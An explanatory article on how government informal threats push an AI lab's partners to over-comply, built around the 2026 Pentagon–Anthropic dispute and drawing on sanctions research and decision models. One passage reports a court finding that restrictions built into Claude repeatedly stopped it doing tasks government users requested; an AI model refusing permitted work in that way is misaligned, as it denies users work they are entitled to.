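# Over-compliance with government threats as a source of pressure on AI labs

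## Informal threats, over-compliance and the partners of an AI lab

On 27 February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote on X that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic told the court that within days some customers had ended contracts and prospective clients had pulled out of negotiations. *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that on 24 March a government lawyer agreed before a federal judge that the instruction had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

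A government can hurt a company without using any legal power against it. Officials threaten the company, and the firms that deal with it cut ties to protect themselves, often going further than any law requires. Most of what researchers know about this comes from cases of banks dropping risky clients and firms obeying economic sanctions too broadly. The Anthropic dispute is the one large case so far that involves an AI developer, or "lab". It raises the question of how far such pressure can make a lab abandon limits it has set on the use of its models.

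### The terms

An informal threat is an official's warning of harm that is not yet backed by a legal order. It can come in a statement, post, call or meeting. For example, a fire inspector might remark to a landlord that buildings with a certain tenant tend to fail inspection. A partner is any firm the target of a threat depends on, such as a customer, contractor, reseller, cloud host, bank or insurer. A bakery's partners include the café chain that buys half its bread and the bank that handles its card payments.

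Over-compliance means giving up dealings that the law, read correctly, still allows. A shop over-complies if it stops selling kitchen knives altogether after a ban on selling them to children. Anticipatory compliance means obeying an expected rule before it is in force, as when a landlord removes gas boilers a year ahead of an expected ban. If the ban turns out to cover only new buildings, the landlord has over-complied.

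The other two terms come from finance. De-risking means that a bank ends or restricts business with whole classes of client instead of judging each client's risk, for example by closing the account of every money-transfer shop in a city because a few laundered money. Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties outside the sanctioning state's jurisdiction for dealing with a sanctioned target. A bank in Dubai might lose access to US dollars for handling an Iranian firm's payments, even if it broke none of its own country's laws. Hegseth's instruction was similar, but American contractors are within US jurisdiction, so the term does not strictly apply.

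Scholars have developed the concept of over-compliance mainly for sanctions, and there is no generally accepted definition. In *Sanctions Overcompliance* (2023), Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor at the University of Virginia, gives a deliberately broad one, under which a firm over-complies when it goes beyond what the sanctions legally require and "refrains from an otherwise desirable transaction" connected with a sanctioned country or person. He also quotes Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral coercive measures, who in 2022 described "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions". She attributed these restraints to de-risking, fear of accidentally breaking a rule, reputational or other business risks, and the cost of compliance.

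Both definitions take the legal requirement as the baseline. Verdier's also requires that the firm would otherwise have wanted the deal, and it leaves the motive open. Douhan's has no such test, but it ties the restraint to a list of self-protective motives. Under Verdier's definition, a contractor that had already decided to leave Claude for a cheaper rival does not over-comply, whatever reason it gives in public, because it gives up nothing it wanted. A firm that quits a profitable deal out of moral disgust probably does over-comply under Verdier's definition, but disgust is not among Douhan's motives. Counting cases under Verdier's definition requires some evidence of what the firm would have done without the threat.

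Verdier separates several ways of overshooting, which often occur together:

- A firm gives up too many kinds of transaction. A US bank ends all business with a Russian bank, for instance, when the sanctions bar only certain accounts.
- It shuns people or companies that are not targets at all, such as a bank whose chief executive is under sanctions when the bank itself is not.
- It obeys rules that do not bind it, as a European bank does if it cuts off a Russian company that only the United States has sanctioned.

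Each of these has a counterpart in the AI case. A defense contractor could drop Claude from its civilian work as well as its military work. A company with no defense work could stop doing business with Anthropic anyway. And small software developers told the federal court for the Northern District of California that they did not know whether they could still use open-source code that Claude might have helped write.

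### Three routes of state pressure

A state can put pressure on a lab by refusing to buy from it. All sides in the litigation, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another vendor. Such a refusal costs the lab only the state's own business. In July 2025 Anthropic had won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and before the dispute it expected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. Refusing to buy also requires a procurement decision by someone with authority over the contract, and a long-term ban on a supplier, known as debarment, ordinarily requires advance notice and a formal chance to object.

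A state can also act as a regulator, using orders and penalties. Three days before his post, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Such an order needs a basis in statute, and the lab can challenge it in court.

Pressure through partners works differently because private firms make the decisions that harm the lab. A firm can usually decline to renew with a supplier without giving a reason, so the supplier can lose the business without any official signing anything. An official only has to make the firm believe that staying would hurt it. Often the firm believes this because the government has power over it too, as a buyer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*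 (2026), Judge Rita Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's instruction "by quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with firms that ignored it. A contractor that lost a bid for that reason might never be able to prove it.

Courts can still review a threat that works without any legal act. Lin held in the same order that the post was a final agency action, which judges can review, because it required firms to comply immediately. The government conceded that no statute supported it. The post is therefore a borderline example of an informal threat, because it had the form of an order but no lawful power behind it. A clearer example is Hegseth's warning at the 24 February meeting that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to give way or lose its dealings with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon.

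### Anthropic's two red lines

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to give up two safety red lines. A safety red line is a use of its models that a lab refuses to permit for any customer. Anthropic's were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit describes such a weapon as a system that, on its own, identifies an object as a military target, determines that the criteria for attack are satisfied, and launches the strike.

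The Pentagon instead wanted an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the lab. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, and its terms for military users already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, so the disagreement was only about the two remaining uses.

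Anthropic objected to the two uses for different reasons. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. Better models could in principle remove that objection. On surveillance, it also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it added that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would not close that legal gap, and neither would an "all lawful uses" term, because it defers to existing law.

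It is not clear how firm Anthropic's limits were. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, declared in the litigation that the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception. Michael was involved in the dispute, but Lin also understood Anthropic to have suggested that it might waive the limits in specific circumstances.

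To the Pentagon, that phone call showed why a commander cannot plan an operation around a supplier's permission. In its view, elected officials and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and a company that adds its own prohibitions takes part of that decision for itself. The D.C. Circuit found the practical worry well supported. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform.

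The Northern District of California viewed the facts differently. The refusals that the government cited had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. On the special government models, the two red lines existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also confirmed that the company had no objection to the overseas use. These facts considerably weaken the fear of sabotage. They weaken the complaint about control less, because even a purely contractual limit gives a vendor grounds to object during an operation.

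### The two statutes on supply chain risk

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain systems and contracts. Hegseth issued two against Anthropic in letters dated 3 March 2026, under separate laws. The older law is 10 U.S.C. 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. It grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and has a wider scope and a longer procedure.

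| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency, including the Pentagon |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Technology within reach | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons, and information technology bought for inclusion in them | Information technology in general, including cloud services, telecommunications, and products with embedded or incidental information technology |
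| Steps before acting | Consult procurement or other relevant officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; notify congressional committees, with a discussion of the alternatives | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs; notify the supplier and allow 30 days for a reply; make the same written findings and specify their scope; notify Congress |
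| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice in the statute | Advance notice, which the agency may delay for an urgent national security interest |

Until Congress simplified section 3252 in December 2024, the secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The Northern District of California found that the department's own regulations still require both the recommendation and the assessment.

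The difference between "adversary" in section 3252 and "any person" in section 4713 affected the rulings. Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, which a supplier's open insistence on contract terms does not resemble. On section 4713, the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can pose a risk without any bad motive, so what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, prefers the dissent, in which Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant intentional subversion by deceptive means. In October 2026 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which remained open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department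 of War*.

Those disputes concern who may be designated. The two laws are alike in what a designation forbids. Each authorizes only "covered procurement actions", and an agency can take one only "in the course of conducting a covered procurement". The agency can refuse the supplier's bid, withhold consent to a subcontract with the supplier, or direct a contractor to exclude the supplier from subcontracts under the government contract. Neither law gives an agency power over what a contractor buys for its other business.

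DFARS's *Applicability*, part of the Pentagon's procurement rulebook, also limits the section 3252 rules to purchases for covered systems, and a related rule excludes equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. The section 4713 notice, which Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition to the D.C. Circuit, likewise referred to the use of Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's "covered procurements".

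Government lawyers accepted much of this in the section 3252 case, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026) by Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises federal contractors. They said the designation did not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project, and that contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. They said a contractor could even write software for a national security system with a Claude model under a general license.

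The government had a reason to do more than stop buying Claude. Even after the Pentagon stopped buying it directly, Claude could still reach military systems through a contractor's product, and the government argued that ordinary procurement powers were inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That argument supports excluding Claude from the military's supply chain, but not from a contractor's customer-service chatbot.

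A contract can forbid more than a statute does. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer instructed officials to write the prohibition on Anthropic's products into all current and future contracts with defense firms. Main contractors often have to pass such duties on to their subcontractors, a practice called flow-down. The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude even as a coding tool, though it would need some basis other than the section 3252 designation. A firm's legal obligations therefore depend on both the designations in force and its own contracts.

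A contractor complied if it removed Anthropic as a subcontractor on a weapons system after receiving an instruction under a valid designation. If it removed Anthropic on 28 February, before any designation existed, that was anticipatory compliance. If it also stopped its accountants from using Claude, though no contract clause required this, it over-complied.

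## Why partners do more than the law requires: the theory

A contractor that bars its accountants from using Claude, when no rule requires it, gives up a useful tool and gains no legal protection. The decision can still make financial sense, because the contractor accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a small chance of a much larger one.

### The partner's decision

Suppose a partner believes that if it keeps dealing with a lab, the state may take away its government business. Let p be the chance of that punishment, as the partner sees it, and L the value of the business at stake. Leaving the lab has costs too. The partner loses V, the yearly advantage of the lab's product over the next best one, and pays S, the one-off cost of switching. Over a single year it does better by cutting the tie when

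p × L > V + S

Dividing both sides by L gives the partner's threshold, (V + S) / L, which is the chance of punishment above which it leaves.

Suppose an invented software firm has $40 million at stake. The lab's product is worth $0.6 million a year more to it than a rival's (V), and switching would cost $0.2 million (S). Its threshold for switching is therefore a 2% chance of punishment (0.8 / 40). If a rival's model is almost as good and easy to swap in, so that V and S are $0.1 million each, the threshold falls to 0.5%, or one in 200.

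The law affects this decision only through p. A lawyer may assure the firm that the tie is legal, but if the firm sees a 3% chance that an official will hold the tie against it when the next contract comes up, it expects to lose $1.2 million by staying and $0.8 million by leaving, so it leaves.

The threshold depends heavily on how L and p are measured. L should be measured as lost profit, not lost revenue. If the $40 million were revenue on which the firm earned 10%, L would be $4 million and the threshold 20%, unless losing the contracts also left the firm with idle staff and offices. p should include only the risk that leaving would remove, so a firm that expects officials to punish it whatever it does has no reason to leave.

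Experience with sanctions suggests why even a rare punishment can strongly influence companies' decisions. US agencies collected more than $15 billion from financial institutions for sanctions violations in the years before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, including $8.9 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas, according to Gordon (2025), in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*. Few clients earn a bank enough to justify even a small risk of a penalty that large.

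### Vague rules

If a rule is clear, a firm can do everything it allows and stop there. Verdier calls a firm that does this a "sanctions optimizer". If the rule is vague, the firm has to guess where the legal limit is, and economists have worked out how far it will stay from the likely limit.

In the model of Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a firm chooses how much of some activity to carry out, x. More of it brings the firm more benefit, B(x), but does more harm to others, H(x). Only afterwards does a court decide how much was legal. F(x) is the chance that the firm's choice turns out to be too much. If violators must pay for all the harm they do, the firm expects to gain

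B(x) − F(x)H(x)

The best level of activity for society is the one at which a little more would add as much harm as benefit. At that level, the firm's expected gain from doing slightly more is

[1 − F(x)]H′(x) − F′(x)H(x)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, which tempts the firm to do more. The part after it reflects the chance of paying for everything, which grows as the firm does more and so pushes it to hold back. If holding back wins, the firm over-complies.

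Whether a firm over-complies depends mostly on the penalty for a slight violation. If violators pay only for the harm they do beyond the legal limit, the fine for a slight violation is close to zero, so the term F′(x)H(x) drops out and the firm never over-complies. If every violator pays the same fixed fine, the firm keeps cutting back as long as each further cut lowers its expected fine by more than the benefit it gives up. Hegseth's threat was closer to a fixed fine, because a contractor with a single Claude subscription faced the same loss as one that had built its products on Claude.

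Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, reprints one of Calfee and Craswell's simulations and adds the probability that the firm's choice turns out to be legal. The legal limit averages 500, which is also the best level for society. Only the spread of possible limits around 500 changes.

| Spread of possible limits (standard deviation) | Level the firm chooses | Chance that this level is legal |
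|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 50 | 425 | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

With moderate vagueness, the firm gives up almost a fifth of the activity that the average limit would allow. With extreme vagueness, it exceeds that limit, because holding back no longer makes it much safer. Raskolnikov warns against relying on the most extreme cases, since they imply that even perfect compliance might be found illegal. That is odd for an ordinary law, but less odd for a threat that depends on an official's mood. If the model is right, officials who want partners to leave do best by being vague about what they will punish while reliably sparing the firms that leave.

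Trying to do only what the law requires can also be dangerous. Verdier describes foreign banks that removed identifying details from payment messages before sending them to US banks. The foreign banks argued that they had already checked the payments and only wanted to avoid needless delays. US authorities rejected this argument, and many of the banks paid large fines. Gordon recounts that when Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in 2022, some companies reportedly stopped all services for Russian energy exports, whatever the price, because they feared breaking complicated rules by accident.

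Verdier also says that firms over-comply because they expect sanctions to tighten. A firm that expects a ban expects to pay S sooner or later, so leaving now costs it little more than the V it would have gained before the ban.

### The weakest link

A partnership that is vital to a lab may matter little to the partner. *Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) describes the same imbalance on the internet, where governments that could not easily reach a speaker pressured the companies that carried the speech. One more customer earns an internet provider very little, so official displeasure alone can outweigh the income. Kreimer observed that it is "almost always cheaper to drop a marginal website than to employ counsel". A cautious provider may drop the customer even when the expected loss from keeping it is no greater than the expected gain, much as people buy insurance.

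In his most striking example, Pennsylvania officials made about 400 requests for providers to block sites that allegedly contained child pornography. Providers complied without a court order in all but one instance. When one provider demanded an order, the attorney general issued a press release that in effect accused it of aiding pedophilia. In blocking the roughly 400 targeted addresses, the providers also blocked around 1.2 million innocent sites. Few companies want to be seen defending child pornography, so the case probably overstates how readily firms would abandon an AI lab. The overblocking is more informative, because it suggests firms will accept a great deal of damage to others when precision costs them money.

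Partners are also less likely than the target to go to court. A provider that wins a case keeps only its profit from the customer, while the customer may have a whole business or cause at stake. The hypothetical software firm would be unlikely to sue its largest customer over $0.8 million.

In principle the lab could pay partners to stay. At a 3% chance of punishment, a discount of just over $0.4 million a year would keep the software firm, but at 10% the discount would have to be more than $3.2 million. The lab would also have to find out which customers were wavering, or give the discount to everyone. Kreimer doubts that markets can reliably solve the problem for speech.

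The weakest-link argument does not apply to every partner. A cloud company that earns large sums reselling a lab's models has a high V, and may have a high threshold even if it does a lot of business with the state. The weak links are firms that have valuable government contracts and only a minor use for the lab's product.

### Who takes the blame

The people in a firm who assess the risk of punishment often have different incentives from the firm as a whole. A compliance officer who approves a tie that later brings punishment may lose their job. If the officer advises dropping a good supplier, the cost falls on another department, and nobody can prove that the advice was unnecessary. Verdier mentions pressure from executives and employees who worry about personal liability.

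*Skewing the Results* (Langevoort and Rasmussen, 1997) argues that outside lawyers face a similar imbalance. The client sees the lawyer's mistake if a court strikes down a deal the lawyer approved, but no one finds out whether a warning was right if the client abandons the deal because of it. Hourly fees also tempt lawyers to exaggerate risk, because a deal that looks risky but manageable needs more legal work. Clients may know that lawyers exaggerate, but not by how much, so they cannot easily correct for it.

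Langevoort and Rasmussen expect lawyers to exaggerate a risk most when it is noticeable but unlikely. The thresholds in the invented example fall in that range. If a lawyer puts a 1% risk at 4%, a firm with a 2% threshold will leave when it should have stayed.

Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on how often lawyers do this. In August 2026, FutureCIO's *Overcautious counsel costs enterprises US$17M annually* reported some survey evidence from the consultancy Gartner. Gartner estimated that companies missed or scaled back opportunities worth $672,000 per lawyer in a typical legal department because of poorly matched legal advice. This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the estimate rests on what in-house lawyers reported and Gartner sells advice to legal departments.

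Raskolnikov expects pressure in the opposite direction, because clients who want to go ahead with their plans push their lawyers to accept less and less effort as enough to satisfy a vague rule. Over time the usual reading becomes more lenient, unless the government clarifies the rule or reminds people that its meaning is still uncertain. Many of Raskolnikov's examples come from tax and large corporate deals, where a lenient reading can be worth a great deal of money. A contractor that stands to save $0.8 million on software has less reason to argue with its lawyers. But if the same process applies to contractors, over-compliance should fade when officials stop repeating the threat.

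### How exits spread

When one firm stops using a lab's product, its contracts can lead other firms to stop too. A main contractor that has promised not to use the product may pass the restriction down (a "flow-down") by asking its subcontractors to certify that they do not use it either. A subcontractor that uses the product only for unrelated work then has to decide whether the certificate covers that work, and signing a false certificate can bring legal trouble. Removing the product everywhere makes the certificate safe to sign, so a narrow duty can become a much broader one.

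Legal advice also leads more partners to leave. A law firm may send the same alert to hundreds of clients with different contracts, so the safest general advice is whatever suits the clients most at risk. Langevoort and Rasmussen suggest that the legal profession passes on warnings more readily than reassurance, and that this can lead even unbiased lawyers to go along with their colleagues.

Seeing a firm leave can also directly raise other firms' estimates of p. They may suspect that the firm knows something they don't, or reason that officials with limited time can punish a few remaining firms more easily than a crowd. Kreimer similarly argues that when a censor's enforcement budget is fixed, each speaker's chance of punishment falls as the number of speakers grows.

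The sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* shows how such influence can add up. In his models, a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The same idea applies to firms if each exit changes what the other firms believe about p.

In a simplified example, ten firms have thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, and each leaves as soon as its estimate of the chance of punishment reaches its threshold. All ten start with an estimate of 1% and add one percentage point for each exit they see. The firm with the 1% threshold leaves at once, which raises the others' estimates to 2%. The firm with the 2% threshold then leaves, and the process continues until all ten have gone. Nine of the ten would have stayed if they had seen no one else leave.

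If the fourth firm's threshold is 6% instead of 4%, the cascade stops after three exits, because the belief then stands at 4% and the lowest remaining threshold is 5%. Seven firms stay, although the average threshold has risen only from 5.5% to 5.7%. Granovetter concluded that groups with similar average preferences can behave very differently, so it is risky to infer what individuals wanted from what the group did. A mass exit does not necessarily mean that most of the firms were badly frightened to begin with.

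The gap that keeps the seven firms from leaving is easily closed. If officials repeat the threat and the belief rises one point to 5%, the fifth firm leaves. That raises the belief to 6%, and the rest follow. A firm that leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a cheaper rival, has the same effect if the others think it left because of the threat. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found something similar when they revisited Granovetter's model, where a little randomness in individual behavior made the outcome less sensitive to small gaps between thresholds.

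Real exits are less orderly than this. Many firms let a contract lapse, and other firms never hear of it. A famous company's departure probably affects others' estimates of p more than a small company's does, and a famous company that publicly stays may lower everyone's estimate.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Political scientists have a related theory of how states use private companies against a target. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the premise that many global networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state can use these hubs as weapons if it has effective jurisdiction over them and the domestic institutions to exploit them. Farrell and Newman identify a "panopticon effect", in which the state gathers valuable information from the network, and a "chokepoint effect", in which it denies an adversary access. Their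 main case studies are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

AI labs also depend on hubs. A few cloud companies host their models and sell them to many other businesses, and large defense contractors have long chains of suppliers. Certificates from those suppliers could show the state who uses a lab's products. If a cloud company withdrew, the lab could lose many customers at once, without one customer's departure prompting another's.

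But the two theories point to different partners. Farrell and Newman's theory treats hubs as the most important, because controlling them gives the state the most power. The theory based on the partner's own decision suggests that a hub that earns a lot from the lab may be among the last to leave voluntarily. To get its cooperation, the state might then need a legal order or a threat large enough to outweigh that income. Over-compliance can put pressure on the lab without either if many smaller firms leave on their own. Farrell and Newman also write mainly about pressure across borders, whereas an American lab can challenge its own government in American courts.

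### The lab's decision

The lab has to decide whether its safety red line is worth the cost. Let W be what the line is worth to it each year. That includes the staff who might resign if the lab gave way, its reputation with customers, and the lawsuits it avoids by not allowing the use. It also includes conviction, the leaders' belief that the use is wrong. Let E be the yearly profit that the lab expects to lose through partners if it refuses and would keep if it gave way. Leaving aside what the state itself buys, the lab keeps the line while

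W > E

Suppose each of the ten firms in the cascade brings the lab $5 million in yearly profit, and the line is worth $30 million a year to the lab. If all ten firms leave, the lab loses $50 million and would do better to give way. If the cascade stops at three, it loses $15 million and keeps the line. The fourth firm's threshold therefore decides whether the lab changes its policy. If that firm has $40 million at stake with the state, a discount of $0.8 million a year would raise its threshold from 4% to 6% and save the lab $35 million. But the lab would have to know which firm to approach, and a single unexpected exit could still undo the effect.

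E is a forecast of only the losses that giving way would prevent. Partners that have already paid to switch may not come back, so the pressure on the lab may be strongest before most partners leave. A lab that expects ten partners to leave when only three will could give up a line it could have kept.

It is hard to put a dollar value on conviction, and leaders who think a use is plainly wrong may refuse to allow it no matter how much money the lab loses. Pressure from partners can then shrink the lab without changing its policy. Giving in also has a downside that is easy to overlook, because officials who have seen a threat work may use it again.

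### What the theory predicts

The model is useful only if it can fail. It leads to several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Exits should be most common among firms with a lot of profit at stake with the state. Firms that neither have nor want government business should mostly stay.
- Firms should leave sooner where close substitutes exist. A company that uses a lab's chatbot for office work can replace it more easily than one that has built its own product around the lab's model.
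- Vague threats should cause more exits than precise ones, unless they are so vague that leaving seems to offer no protection. Because the model multiplies p by L, vagueness should matter most to firms with large government contracts.
- Exits should come in bursts after new threats or well-known departures, and slow down when officials go quiet.

Statistical studies of firms under sanctions can test some of these predictions on a larger scale than the single AI case. If firms that do no business with the government left as often as defense contractors did, the model would be missing something important, such as firms' fear for their reputations.

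### The objection from ordinary prudence

Firms that cut ties may just be careful, and Verdier defends much over-compliance on this ground. Compliance staff have limited time and must judge risks roughly, so no one should expect them to follow a complicated rule exactly. Governments also have a reason to leave rules uncertain, because clear rules show evaders how far they can safely go.

A government could go further and argue that nothing improper has happened, because suppliers routinely avoid parts that their biggest customer distrusts. On this view, a defense firm that removes Claude after the Pentagon calls it a security risk is responding to a customer that is entitled to care about what goes into its weapons. Like the government's supply-chain argument, this explains only exits from military work.

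A careful decision can still be over-compliance. It is harder to tell whether the threat caused the exit. A firm might have left anyway, for instance because it did not want to rely on a supplier caught up in a long legal fight. Motives can also be mixed. In 2020 the United States barred Americans from trading shares in certain companies it linked to the Chinese military, including the phone maker Xiaomi. Some companies also ended other business with the listed firms, which the rule did not require. Gordon attributes this to both concern about reputation and legal uncertainty.

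The best evidence would compare similar firms with and without government business, before and after a threat. Ordinary doubts about a supplier should affect both groups, while fear of the state should mainly affect the firms with contracts to lose. The firms' next steps would also help distinguish the two motives, since a company worried about reliability has reason to keep the lab and add a second supplier, while one afraid of punishment has to remove the lab entirely. Internal emails and meeting notes from before the exit would be more useful than public explanations, because a firm afraid of the government has good reason not to say so.

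## Statistical studies of firms' responses to sanctions

Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this theory on banks and exporters that deal with sanctioned countries. These firms face much the same choice as a contractor that uses Claude. Researchers can follow thousands of them over many years, which nobody can yet do with the partners of AI labs. The hardest problem for researchers is distinguishing over-compliance from ordinary compliance.

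### The BNP Paribas penalty

Banks can estimate L, the loss from punishment, because US authorities publish their penalties. In the best-known case, BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to plead guilty and pay $8.9736 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The total consisted of an $8.8336 billion forfeiture and a $140 million fine. Over eight years, the bank had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

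The penalty was therefore about as large as the payments, but a bank keeps only a small part of a payment as its fee. If the fee were 0.5% (an invented figure), a 1 in 200 chance of such a penalty would cancel the gain.

The bank also had to part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer. New York's financial regulator barred the business lines at the center of the case from clearing dollar payments through the bank's New York branch for a year. Other banks had good reason to pay attention, and their compliance officers could see that their own jobs might be at stake. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, was praising his own office's work when he said that its seven sanctions cases against large banks since 2009 had led to "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business".

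The BNP Paribas case is a poor guide to p, the chance of punishment, for a bank that tries to obey the law. BNP Paribas removed clients' names from payment messages and kept processing the payments after its own lawyers said they were illegal. A bank that openly serves a lawful customer runs a much smaller risk of punishment.

One penalty can influence many banks because US enforcement is so visible. Olson (2026), summarizing research by Keith Preble and Bryan Early, reports that the US Treasury's sanctions office concentrates on prominent firms, which deters more violations per case than pursuing many small offenders. Large penalties tend to involve the dollar. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* reports that about 20% of the 127 US enforcement actions between the start of the first Trump administration and the end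 of the Biden administration relied on the use of US currency to establish jurisdiction, but those cases produced about 60% of the penalty money.

### Trade after penalties on other firms

If firms learn from other firms' punishments, a US penalty should reduce trade that doesn't involve the penalized firm. In *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, Early and Peterson (2024) looked for this effect in trade between sanctioned states and third countries from 2003 to 2015. They expected this trade to decline more when the United States punished violators more often and more heavily.

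Trade fell significantly after enforcement actions, even when the punished party came from neither of the two trading countries. For example, Italian exports to Iran might fall after Washington fined a Dutch company. This fits the idea that firms raise their estimate of the chance that they will be punished when they see someone else punished.

However, this result is a correlation. The United States could be punishing more violators in the same years that it tightens sanctions in other ways, and trade might then fall even without the fines. Some of the lost trade may also have been illegal, and stopping it would be compliance rather than over-compliance. For example, a fine on a Dutch company could persuade an Italian smuggler to stop.

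### Why falling trade is hard to interpret

Suppose a country imports $100 million of goods a year, a new sanction bans $30 million of that trade, and imports fall to $60 million. If everyone obeys the ban, firms have also given up $10 million of legal trade. If smugglers keep $10 million of the banned trade going, firms have given up $20 million of legal trade, although total imports are the same. If a recession would have cut legal trade by $10 million anyway, over-compliance is zero in the first case and $10 million in the second.

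A study of total trade cannot separate these possibilities. Researchers need to compare dealings that the sanction clearly did not cover with similar dealings that nobody had reason to fear.

The figures in an early study, *Collateral Damage* (Crozet and Hinz, 2016), can easily mislead. It estimated that Western and other sanctioning countries lost $60.2 billion of exports to Russia between December 2013 and June 2015, a period that includes Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. Products that Russia had not banned in retaliation made up 82.2% of the loss. A later version, *Friendly fire*, put the loss at $42 billion up to the end of 2015, still mostly in products Russia had not banned.

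That 82% should not all be called over-compliance, because Western governments had restricted some exports themselves and part of the loss came from obeying their rules. The later version attributes the decline mainly to the greater risk of doing business with Russia, and the earlier one found that disruption to trade finance was an important cause. That risk includes sanctions, but also the chance that a Russian buyer will not be able to pay.

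The targets of sanctions may also cut foreign ties themselves. Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena, in *Crime and Punishment*, studied Russian banks during the sanctions of 2014 to 2019, which came in stages and gave likely targets time to prepare. Compared with similar banks, targeted banks reduced their foreign assets immediately, then reduced them further once the sanctions applied to them. Someone who looked only at the ties between these banks and foreigners could wrongly conclude that the foreigners had withdrawn out of fear, when the Russian banks had withdrawn as a precaution.

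### German banks at home and abroad

Germany has unusually detailed records of banks' foreign holdings. German banks with foreign operations must tell the central bank every month what they hold in each foreign country, and their branches and subsidiaries abroad report separately. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses about 2.4 million of these monthly records, from 2002 to 2015, to study eleven rounds of financial sanctions. It compares how each bank's holdings in a country changed after sanctions with how its holdings changed in countries that were not under sanctions at the time.

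Banks in Germany cut their holdings in sanctioned countries by 38%. Most of these sanctions applied only to listed people and organizations, so a cut of this size suggests that banks also gave up legal business. But the records do not identify individual borrowers. A listed state company might have owed a large share of the money, in which case the law would have required much of the cut.

The banks' responses depended on their location. German banks' affiliates abroad did not significantly change their holdings on average. But banks in member countries of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cut their holdings by 27%, while affiliates in countries outside the FATF, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, increased theirs by 66%. The gap remained when the economists compared banks lending to the same country in the same month, so a fall in demand for credit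 does not explain it.

Differences in the law explain only part of this difference in lending. Some host countries had not imposed the sanctions, but Efing, Goldbach and colleagues (2023) found in the published version of the study that affiliates also lent more in host countries that had enacted the same sanctions as Germany but had weak institutions and anticrime policies. Banks under similar written rules therefore changed their lending in opposite directions.

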